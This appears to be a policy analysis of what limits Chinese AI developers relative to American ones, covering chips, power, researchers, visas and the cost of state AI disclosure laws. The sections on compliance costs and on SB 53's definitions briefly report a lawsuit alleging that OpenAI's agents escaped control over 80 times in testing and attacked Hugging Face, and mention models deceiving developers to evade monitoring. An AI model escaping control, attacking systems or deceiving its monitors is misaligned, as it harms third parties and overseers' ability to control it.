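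- Packaging was the main limit in 2023 and has since eased. Even so, analysts reportedly cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million because of it.

The manufacturers' caution was understandable. Memory companies lost money in 2023 and cut investment, and TSMC's chief executive said he was "very nervous" about whether demand for AI was real. More money from American developers can't quickly undo those decisions.

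CNAS uses the shortage to argue against selling chips to China, because each chip sold there uses factory capacity that could serve an American customer. In March 2026, when H200 sales to China stalled, Nvidia moved TSMC capacity to newer chips that American companies had ordered. The trade-off is real but small for the United States, and the same chips would make a much bigger difference to China. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong equal about 3.5% of the 6.89 million B300-equivalents that the Hudson Institute cites for the American side in 2026.

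Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing a month after CNAS, call time to power the most important factor in a data centre's returns. This is compatible with CNAS's finding. Their Carnegie model compares places to build, and because chips cost about the same everywhere, a worldwide shortage hardly changes the ranking. The model also assumes that chips are ready when the power comes on. If they aren't, an earlier connection gains nothing. If one site is late, its owner may be able to send the chips to another, in which case the country loses less computing power than the site does.

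Companies also differ in what limits them. Microsoft still named energy as its main worry in late 2025, while OpenAI executives said in early 2026 that their limit had shifted from power to chips. Microsoft's later cut to its spending forecast, in October, suggests that chips weren't the only problem, but it concerns one company, and the data-centre delays behind it could have been caused by construction as easily as by power.

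A rough calculation suggests that the limits on chips and power are close together. If all 6.89 million B300-equivalents went into American data centres, they would need about 14 GW. New American power plants should average about 21 GW, and if data centres get half of that, matching their share of demand growth in 2025, they will have 10 or 11 GW. This suggests that developers would soon be short of power again if the chip shortage ended suddenly, though it isn't proof, because some of the chips will go abroad and existing plants can run harder. TSMC's chief executive expects chip supply to catch up with demand in 2027.

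### Permits and AI law

With training compute growing fivefold a year, a three-month delay to every new American data centre would shrink the American lead by three months if algorithms reach China as late as compute does, and by 1.8 months if both sides share them. The effect would be the same whether the delay came from a slow zoning board, which is regulation, or a late shipment of memory, which is not.

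Permits and grid rules cause some of the delays. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that America's fast timelines come largely from places like Texas, not California. They recommend fast-track reviews for projects that meet conditions such as using clean energy or investing in the grid. According to ARI, the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, tells agencies to exempt more data centres from full environmental reviews and to offer federal land for them. Many state governments are just as keen to attract data centres, and by late 2025 at least 37 states had tax incentives for them.

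Local opposition, by contrast, can slow construction. The IEA reports growing resistance over the environment and electricity bills, and McCarthy describes consumer advocates' fear that households will pay for the strain on the grid. Where power plants and lines have spare capacity, a large, steady customer can lower everyone's bills by sharing the fixed costs, but bills may rise where a utility has to build new ones. The delay caused by opposition is especially hard to estimate, because a developer that one county turns away can often build in another.

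The rules on permits and grid connections are separate from AI law. Zoning boards and utilities have no say over what a model can do or when its developer may release it. The two are easy to confuse in California, which has both slow data-centre projects and an AI transparency law. A Californian developer can avoid the slow projects by putting its chips in Texas, but it is still subject to California's AI law. If Congress overrode every state AI law, data centres would still have to wait for the same permits, grid connections and transformers.

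## Researchers

A general shortage of skilled people probably doesn't explain why Chinese models are behind. China now educates more of the world's top AI researchers than any other country, and a growing share of them stay there to work. American developers still hire many of the best, including a large number who grew up in China. Head counts may also greatly understate the importance of a few exceptional people, whom the available studies are poor at identifying.

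### Where top researchers come from and where they work

The best-known data come from MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), which looked at researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. It used the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough stand-in for origin. The 2019 sample had 675 researchers.

| | NeurIPS 2019 | NeurIPS 2022 |
|---|---|---|
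| Papers accepted | 1,428 | 2,671 |
| Authors with a first degree from China | 29% | 47% |
| Authors working at American institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Authors working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| Authors working outside their home country | 55% | 42% |

The American share fell, but the conference almost doubled in size. If the number of authors per paper stayed the same, the number of authors working in the United States grew by about a third, while the number in China grew almost fivefold.

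More Chinese researchers were also staying in China. In 2019, 37% of those with a Chinese first degree worked at Chinese institutions. The tracker has no figure for 2022, but it can't have been much above 60%, even if everyone at a Chinese institution had taken their first degree in China.

These figures are old. The 2022 conference took place around the time ChatGPT came out. They also include many academics who have never trained a large model and leave out people at companies that have stopped publishing. Stanford HAI found that companies working without academic partners produced 17 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2021 but only six of the top 100 of 2024, even though companies built over 90% of notable models in 2025. Papers are therefore becoming a worse guide to who builds frontier models.

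### Did Chinese researchers leave the United States?

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed up on the 2019 sample for the Carnegie Endowment in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* Of the 100 researchers of Chinese origin in the sample who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions six years later, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

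That is close to the historical norm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had earlier found that 91% of Chinese students who earned AI doctorates in the United States were still there five years later. It is still a little surprising that so many stayed, because the years after 2019 brought visa delays, prosecutions of Chinese scientists that often collapsed, and pandemic travel bans. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt racially profiled by the US government.

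Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. More than half of the 41 were at seven large technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Tesla, where they may well be working on something other than frontier models. The study also doesn't cover people who never came to the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang think a larger share of talented Chinese researchers now choose to stay in China, though they call the data limited.

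The United States kept 87% of the group, but the ten who went to China were unusually influential. Two founded start-ups, two became leaders at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot, the company that released Kimi K3.

### Who built DeepSeek's models

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) looks more directly at the people who build frontier models. It uses OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to trace the careers of the researchers named on DeepSeek's first five papers. A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution added the papers on V3.2 and V4.

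| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Whole recorded career at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Authors of every paper | 31 | 31 |

China can produce capable AI researchers without sending them abroad. But only ten of the 31 people who worked on every paper had spent their whole recorded careers in China, a much lower share than among all the authors. Foreign experience seems to have been more common among the company's core researchers.

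The 31 people who wrote all seven papers are apparently the same 31 who wrote the first five, since anyone in the first group must also be in the second. If so, DeepSeek kept its core team together through more than a year of fame, at least until they had done their work on V4.

The authors weren't all researchers. Of the 197 people on the V3 paper, 30 labelled data and 17 worked in business or compliance. OpenAlex also seems to have mixed up some people who share a name. It lists current DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital and a health company. Its record for a Wenfeng Liang, the name of DeepSeek's founder, shows repeated moves between the two countries that don't fit the founder's public biography. Such mistakes would usually add foreign affiliations, so the share who never left China may be higher than the table suggests. But a student who went abroad and published nothing there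 would appear to have stayed.

Zegart and Johnston find that most DeepSeek authors with American experience went back to China, and conclude that the United States trains researchers and then loses them. This is compatible with the Carnegie result because the two studies sample different groups. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers work in the United States and 100 go home. A study that starts with the 1,000 will show that 90% stayed, while a study of employees at Chinese companies can include only the 100 who left. DeepSeek's author lists therefore can't show what share of Chinese researchers leave the United States. Measuring how much those who left have helped DeepSeek would take data that the Carnegie sample doesn't include.

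### The 89% fall

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone. The full chapter shows that this figure is arrivals minus departures, so the fall could mean fewer arrivals, more departures, or both.

The net flow peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025. These figures are 12-month rolling averages, apparently of monthly flows, which would make the net gain about 3,900 people in 2022 and 312 in 2025.

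The United States had 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the same data, more than four times as many as India, the next country on the list. Even the 2022 inflow was under 2% of that number, so a few years of low inflow would barely change the total. The effect could be larger among young researchers, who are more likely to move.

The data come from Zeki, a company that identifies talent only outside China, so they can't show whether people are moving from the United States to Chinese developers. They also cover fields such as medical imaging and bioinformatics, and count a future chief scientist the same as anyone else. The 89% figure is good evidence that the United States has become less attractive or harder to enter, but weak evidence about the few hundred people who matter most to the lag.

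### Visas and travel limits

Most skilled foreigners who take a job in the United States need a work visa, often an H-1B. The government issues 65,000 H-1Bs a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas. Twenty states sued, and in June 2026 a federal judge struck the fee down, as CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026) reports. He ruled that it was a tax Congress had never authorised.

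In July, an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling against the $100,000 H-1B fee, according to a Reuters report by Raymond (2026). The Department of Homeland Security then proposed a fee of $103,265 through the ordinary rulemaking process, according to the Bureaucracy Times blog post *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026). On 18 September, Trump extended the original fee to September 2027 and ordered more scrutiny of employers that hire foreigners (The New Indian Express, *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*, 2026). Anderson (2026), in *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, notes that the courts had blocked the fee he extended.

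A frontier developer could easily pay $100,000 for a researcher. Start-ups and universities, which train many of the people frontier developers later hire, would find it harder. For the largest companies, the cap and the uncertainty probably matter more than the cost, because an employer willing to pay can still fail to get a visa.

If visa limits left American developers with 10% fewer researchers, and algorithms improved 2.7-fold a year instead of threefold as a result, the United States would, by a rough estimate, lose about two weeks of progress for each year this lasted. China's lag would shrink by less than that if Chinese developers also slowed down because they had fewer American methods to copy, but it could shrink by more if the missing researchers were among the best.

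Making Chinese researchers unwelcome could also help China directly, because people who move take their knowledge with them. According to the lag formula, if American algorithms reached China six months sooner, the lag would shrink by 2.4 months. Simon (2026), in a Quincy Institute brief, argues that American restrictions on educational exchange harm American talent more than they harm China. The Carnegie and DeepSeek studies make this plausible, but neither measures it.

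On 1 October 2025 Beijing introduced the K visa for young foreign science and technology graduates, who can apply without a job offer from a Chinese employer. Foreigners have played a very small part in Chinese AI so far. In the 2025 study, 98% of the DeepSeek authors had been affiliated with a Chinese institution at some point. Keeping Chinese researchers at home is probably more important to Beijing. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information reported that DeepSeek had taken some employees' passports. Such limits make it harder for American companies to recruit Chinese researchers, but they may also discourage those already abroad from returning.

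### Why American developers pay more

ARI reports that Chinese government programmes offer top researchers signing bonuses of more than $400,000, plus housing and other benefits. American companies have allegedly offered bonuses of up to $100 million. Such high pay suggests that the United States is short of elite researchers.

But the difference in pay is partly a result of the difference in compute. If a B300 costs $50,000, the average leading American developer has about $68 billion worth of chips, and the average leading Chinese developer has $6.5 billion worth. A researcher who finds a way to get 1% more out of the chips saves the American company about $685 million and the Chinese company $65 million, so the same work is worth about ten times as much in the United States.

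American companies can easily outbid Chinese ones for researchers. Dan Wang, writing for Freedom Frequency, says Chinese researchers come to the United States for the extra compute and talented colleagues as well as the pay. If he is right, export controls on chips help the United States recruit, and a Chinese developer with more chips would probably find hiring easier.

China's larger supply of graduates helps its AI developers less than the totals suggest. ARI cites a projection of 77,000 new Chinese doctorates in science and engineering in 2025, compared with about 40,000 in the United States. The Chinese figure is more than 250 times Moonshot's headcount. A developer that small won't run out of graduates, but it may struggle to find someone who has already trained a very large model.

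### Can researchers replace chips?

More or better researchers could partly make up for a shortage of chips by designing experiments more carefully and learning more from small ones. At some point, though, someone has to run the experiment. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far one can replace the other. They use a production function, a formula that gives the amount of research effort *F* from research compute *K* and labour *L*:

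$$F(K, L) = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here *γ* sets the relative importance of compute, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a developer that wants to keep costs down will use *σ*% more compute per researcher. Each input can replace the other fairly easily when *σ* is above one, but when it is near zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers.

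The table applies this to a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute. The example assumes that both inputs count equally (*γ* = 0.5) and gives research effort as a percentage of the rival's.

| Elasticity | Effort with as many researchers | Effort with twice as many | Researchers needed to match the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46% | 82% | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 32% | 45% | 10 times as many |
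| 0.5 | 18% | 19% | No number is enough |
| Near 0 | 10% | 10% | No number is enough |

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers in those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, the resulting estimate of 2.58 means that compute is a good substitute for people.

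But models also got much bigger, so testing an idea at close to full size took more compute. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, they got an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. So one version of the calculation implies that China could make up for its disadvantage in chips with two or three times as many researchers, while the other implies that extra researchers couldn't make up for it at all.

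Neither estimate is solid. Each rests on 27 observations, one per company per year, and the headcounts include staff who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but when they calculate compute prices differently, one estimate falls from 2.58 to below one, at 0.89.

Another problem with the near-zero estimate is that it relies on assumed figures for research compute. The companies don't publish theirs, so Whitfill and Wu assume that it is always a third of training compute. In the version based on frontier experiments, this puts training compute on both sides of the equation. The model explains 98% of the variation, but much of that fit follows automatically from the overlap. The assumption also means that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could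 be badly wrong if it did.

An earlier paper, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), assumed an elasticity of one in its main model. That is a reasonable middle guess. At that value, a Chinese developer with a tenth of the compute would need ten times as many equally good researchers to make up the difference.

Chinese companies' behaviour suggests that the elasticity is below 2.58. ByteDance and Tencent can afford to hire more people and have plenty of graduates to choose from. If two or three times as many researchers could replace the missing chips, hiring them would be much easier than borrowing billions for data centres or renting chips abroad. Yet Tencent warned in November that its next model might take longer because it had less compute. The companies may also be unable to find enough good researchers, in which case they are short of both people and chips.

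### When AI systems do the research

Until recently, a developer couldn't turn chips into researchers. Now it can run AI agents that do some of the same work. Whitfill and Wu represent this by changing the amount of labour to

$$L = H + \frac{A K_{\text{inf}}}{c}$$

where *H* is the number of human researchers, *K*<sub>inf</sub> is the compute that runs AI workers, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *c* is the compute that one AI worker needs.

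AI agents are already doing research on a large scale. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code that serves models. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

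If all research consisted of such tasks, each took equally long and checking the results took no time, a 46% success rate would leave people with 54% of the work, so they could finish about 1.9 times as fast. This is an upper limit, because researchers have to find out which attempts failed and many projects take much longer than four hours. The comparable limit for March was 1.3.

AI labour also uses a lot of compute. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. At that rate, 42 days of use costs as much as the disputed H-1B fee. If each of Moonshot's roughly 300 employees used as much, the total would be $180 million a year, more than the $141 million MiniMax spent on all its research compute. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, but running them still takes up chips that could be serving customers.

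So far, China's large supply of researchers has partly offset its lack of chips. Automating research would weaken that advantage. Suppose two developers each have 1,000 human researchers, but the first has ten times as much compute as the second. If the first developer's AI agents do the work of 500 people and the second's do the work of 50, the first has about 1.4 times as much total research labour. If the agents do the work of 20,000 and 2,000 people, the first has seven times as much.

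Once AI agents do almost all the work, a developer with a tenth of the compute would have a tenth as many AI researchers and could run a tenth as many experiments. In the production function, that gives a tenth of the research effort, whatever the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips. The difference could be larger if American agents are also better or cheaper to run, or somewhat smaller because running agents depends heavily on memory bandwidth, where China is less far behind.

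The leader might even pull away. Better algorithms let a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers can improve the algorithms further. In Whitfill and Wu's model, algorithms improve at the rate

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F^{\lambda}$$

where *θ* is a measure of productivity, *φ* shows whether past progress makes new ideas easier or harder to find, and *λ* allows for wasted effort when many researchers work at once. If the elasticity is above one, progress can speed up without limit on a fixed number of chips as long as *φ* + *λ* is more than one. If the elasticity is below one, experiments become the bottleneck, and *φ* alone has to be more than one. Whitfill and Wu think that is implausible, because human researchers could then have set off the same explosion without any help from AI.

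But people may remain the bottleneck for some time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only humans can do, and assumes that neither kind can easily make up for a lack of the other. Cheaper AI lets a developer do more of the work that AI can already do, while more capable AI leaves fewer tasks for people. If choosing which experiments to run stays a human job, a developer with ten times as many agents may have to wait for the same few people to decide what the agents should do. China could compete much better in that case, because it has people who can make those decisions, and DeepSeek has apparently kept its own.

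## What disclosure rules require and what they cost

The main American disclosure laws cover a handful of developers and mostly require documents that those developers already published. If compliance cost a leading developer $100 million a year, a figure that is probably far too high, China's lag would shrink by about a day. The laws could do more harm by delaying releases, exposing secrets or leading to stricter rules.

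### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Before then, DLA Piper predicted in *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) that it would be the broadest public transparency law for American AI developers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares the text of SB 53 (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and the amended RAISE Act (the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*) with the European Union's AI Act. The EU column includes the code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act.

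| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁵ FLOP for the strictest duties |
| Yearly revenue for the full duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No threshold |
| Main documents | Safety framework, report on each new model, summaries of risks from internal use | The same, plus registration every two years | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; safety framework and risk report for the largest models |
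| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

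Both states count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10²⁶ threshold. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, Grok 4 is well above the threshold and GPT-5 is below it, though OpenAI would still have to comply if another of its models had passed it. Kimi K3's pretraining run probably used about a fifth of the threshold amount of compute, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's about a tenth. The state laws therefore probably don't apply to the leading Chinese developers, and any delay the laws cause would fall only on American companies. The EU's lower threshold can also apply to Chinese models if their developers offer them in Europe.

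Under both state laws, a large developer's safety framework must explain how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it protects the model's parameters from theft and how it uses outside evaluators. The laws define a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The report on each new model gives basic facts, such as which languages the model supports, and summarises the developer's risk assessments. About every three months, the developer sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from models it uses internally.

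Developers above the compute threshold but below $500 million in revenue have to publish only the basic part of the model report. They also have to report serious incidents, but the fines in the table apply only to large developers.

Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, notes that neither law explicitly requires any specific test. Neither law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. New York's registration is the closest to a licence, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without it. But the form covers owners, addresses and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

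New York is preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. It opened the registration portal on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), which adds that Illinois's law, SB 315, also starts in 2027. A week after the portal opened, New York's attorney general announced a team to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

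### Can Washington override the states?

No federal law has displaced these rules so far. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead of "50 discordant State ones", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflict with that goal. Its main tools are lawsuits and cuts to states' broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Neither repeals a state law by itself. A court would have to strike it down, or the state would have to give in. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

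Congress could override the state laws. A draft House bill from June 2026, sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Large developers would still have to disclose catastrophic risks, but they would avoid having to follow different rules in different states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think November's midterm elections could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

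### The case that the rules slow developers down

Jensen Huang of Nvidia told reporters in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would "drag this industry into a halt" and endanger national security. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had complained two months earlier of a "state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz thought the biggest danger of SB 53 was the precedent it set, which could lead to "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes" that start-ups lack the resources to handle.

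The case against these rules is stronger than the slogans suggest. If a model does something alarming, the engineers who understand it best will be trying to fix it when the company's lawyers need their help to work out whether the event meets several states' definitions of an incident. Because a misleading statement about catastrophic risk can bring a fine, the lawyers also want to check every sentence of the next model's risk summary, which may delay its release. The company must also send confidential reports about its best unreleased systems to state offices, which foreign spies might find easier to break into than the company. Once a state has an office for frontier AI, its staff can ask for more information every year.

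All of this is possible. Whether it makes a noticeable difference to the lag depends on the amounts of money and time involved.

### What compliance costs

Most official cost estimates for the EU's AI Act concern a different part of the law, the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI such as screening job applicants. In 2021 the European Commission put the cost of compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking it. According to the study behind these figures, a company with no quality management system would need to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

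The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that often opposes technology regulation, used figures from the same study to estimate that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the study objected that its highest cost rate applied only to the minority of systems that count as high-risk, and only when the company had no suitable procedures in place. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how much of the required work companies would have done without the act.

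That matters even more for frontier developers, because they had already done much of what the new laws require. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. California's legislators acknowledge in SB 53 that the major developers had voluntarily made such frameworks standard practice, although they found the reporting inconsistent. A developer can also meet the law's reporting duty with the system card it would publish anyway, which describes a new model's abilities and risks. The law therefore adds only the cost of what it requires beyond what the company would have written without it.

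For the sake of argument, suppose none of these documents existed and a developer complied as expensively as possible:

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 100 people at $500,000 each | $50 million |
| Outside lawyers and evaluators | – | $25 million |
| Share of the cost of New York's AI office | – | $5 million |
| Fines | One in California and seven in New York | $20 million |
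| Total | | $100 million |

OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 was $16.3 billion, so $100 million would be 0.6% of it. If a developer loses a share *x* of its compute every year, and effective compute grows by a factor of *g* a year, the lag formula used earlier gives

$$\text{days lost} = 365 \times \frac{-\ln(1-x)}{\ln g}$$

The next table applies this to several costs. In each row, the shorter time assumes that effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and the longer time assumes fivefold growth. The third row uses OpenAI's annualised revenue of $25 billion in early 2026.

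| Scenario | Yearly cost | Share of OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill | Reduction in China's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately expensive compliance | $100 million | 0.6% | 0.8–1.4 days |
| Fifty similar state laws, each adding a tenth of the first one's cost | $590 million | 3.6% | 5–8 days |
| The largest possible EU fine, every year | $750 million | 4.6% | 6–11 days |
| Fifty unrelated state laws, each costing $100 million | $5 billion | 31% | 49–83 days |

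Compliance would have to cost $2.0 billion to $3.3 billion a year to shorten the lag by a month. These figures assume the developer could have spent the money on compute instead. In 2026 most leading American developers were short of chips rather than cash, so the real loss would be smaller. OpenAI also planned to triple its compute budget that year, which would make every share in the table about a third as large.

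Researchers' time is harder to replace than money. If compliance took 2% of that time, and algorithms therefore improved 2% less each year, an American developer would lose almost three days of progress a year.

Writing incident reports would take less time than this. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI alleges that the company admitted losing control of its AI agents over 80 times during testing. Even if the law required a report on every such event and each took 100 hours to write, the reports would occupy about four full-time employees for a year.

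A delayed release could set a developer back far more than the paperwork. If lawyers held up a model for two weeks, the measured lag would shrink by up to two weeks, although the company could keep using the model internally and training its successor. SB 53 lets a developer publish its report on the day of release, so it can do most of the work while the model is still in testing. A company that leaves the report until the end, or can't agree on what it may safely admit, will still lose time.

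American models kept improving during SB 53's first year. The highest score by an American model on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 157.3 at the start of 2026 to 174 by November. That is almost 17 points in ten months, compared with 12 at the average pace since late 2024. American models might have improved even faster without the law, but if it had seriously slowed the industry, the effect should be easier to see in these scores.

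### Fifty different laws, or one law fifty times?

A second state's law adds little to developers' compliance costs if it requires the same documents as the first. In Gluck's comparison, California's and New York's definitions of a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident are identical or nearly so, as are the lists of topics a safety framework must cover. New York requires developers to describe how they "handle" each topic, while California uses the word "approach".

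New York differs from California in its ordinary deadline for reporting incidents, which is 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has happened. New York also has the registration scheme and charges developers for its running costs. Its act lacks California's protection for employees who report dangers. A developer can handle most of these differences by following the stricter rule everywhere, so in practice it has one national deadline of 72 hours.

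The two laws are so alike because New York Governor Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought her state's law into line with California's. She had written that the original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Both states may also accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule, though New York would still require a copy.

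So far the states look much more like the second row of the table than the last, but that could change. Other states could copy California's text, as New York largely did, or write their own definitions. If ten states wrote their own, a developer would have good reason to object. The patchwork argument is a reasonable case for one federal disclosure law, but not for having no disclosure law at all.

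It is also stronger for other kinds of AI law. States have separate rules on hiring software, companion chatbots and AI in health care, and these rules can apply to companies of any size. Huang and Sacks tend to discuss all state AI laws together, which makes the burden on frontier developers sound much heavier than it is.

### Uncertainty, secrets and stricter laws

Some of SB 53's definitions are unclear. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Lawyers could argue over whether the attack meets either definition. A cautious company can report a doubtful case,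 so the uncertainty causes it some embarrassment and a few days of staff work.

The uncertainty about safety promises is more serious. Under both state laws, a large developer that breaks its own published framework violates the law, even if the law never required the promise it broke. This gives companies a reason to promise less. Repealing the disclosure laws wouldn't remove the risk, though. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and breaking its own internal policies, and the laws cited on its first page are the state's much older ones on unfair competition and public nuisance.

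Leaked secrets could do more harm than everything else discussed so far. China's lag would shrink by 2.4 months, by the earlier estimate, if American algorithms reached Chinese developers six months sooner. But the laws require risk assessments and safety procedures, not training methods. Developers can also black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger their cybersecurity, if they explain why and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from public records requests.

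The remaining danger is theft from the state offices that hold the confidential summaries. A spy might learn from a summary that an unreleased model is unusually good at hacking, which would be useful, but not how to build one. Chinese developers can learn much more from the models themselves once they are on sale.

The fear of stricter rules has some basis. The RAISE Act already allows New York's AI office to consider further reporting requirements. A proposed successor would give regulators more authority over model development, require audits by state-licensed firms and possibly limit companies' computing resources, according to *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026). By the formula above, a limit that cut a developer's compute by a tenth would delay it by 14 to 24 days, well over ten times the inflated estimate for the paperwork.

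But laws have become weaker as well as stronger. California's governor vetoed a tougher frontier AI bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. New York's amendments cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, so that a first violation now costs at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Disclosure might make heavy rules less likely if it showed that developers were managing the risks well. After the Hugging Face attack it could easily make them more likely, but legislators would have heard about that attack without any disclosure law.

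### What other regulations did to innovation

The best-known evidence that regulation slows technology companies comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jia, Jin and Wagman found that, relative to American start-ups, European start-ups' weekly venture deals fell by 17.6% after the law took effect and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared and that launches of new ones fell by half.

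Disclosure rules would matter a great deal if they did the same to frontier AI, but GDPR applies to almost every business that handles Europeans' personal data, including tiny ones, and restricts what they can do with that data. SB 53 doesn't restrict any input to AI, and very small companies can't trigger it, because renting enough chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million if each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second and costs $2 an hour. A company that only fine-tunes someone else's frontier model shouldn't count either, because the law counts the computing power the company itself has used or plans to use.

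SB 53 doesn't seem to have deterred investors. The four big American cloud companies greatly increased their capital spending in the law's first year. This is weak evidence, since demand for AI could have hidden a small effect, but the increase is nothing like what happened to European start-ups after 2018.

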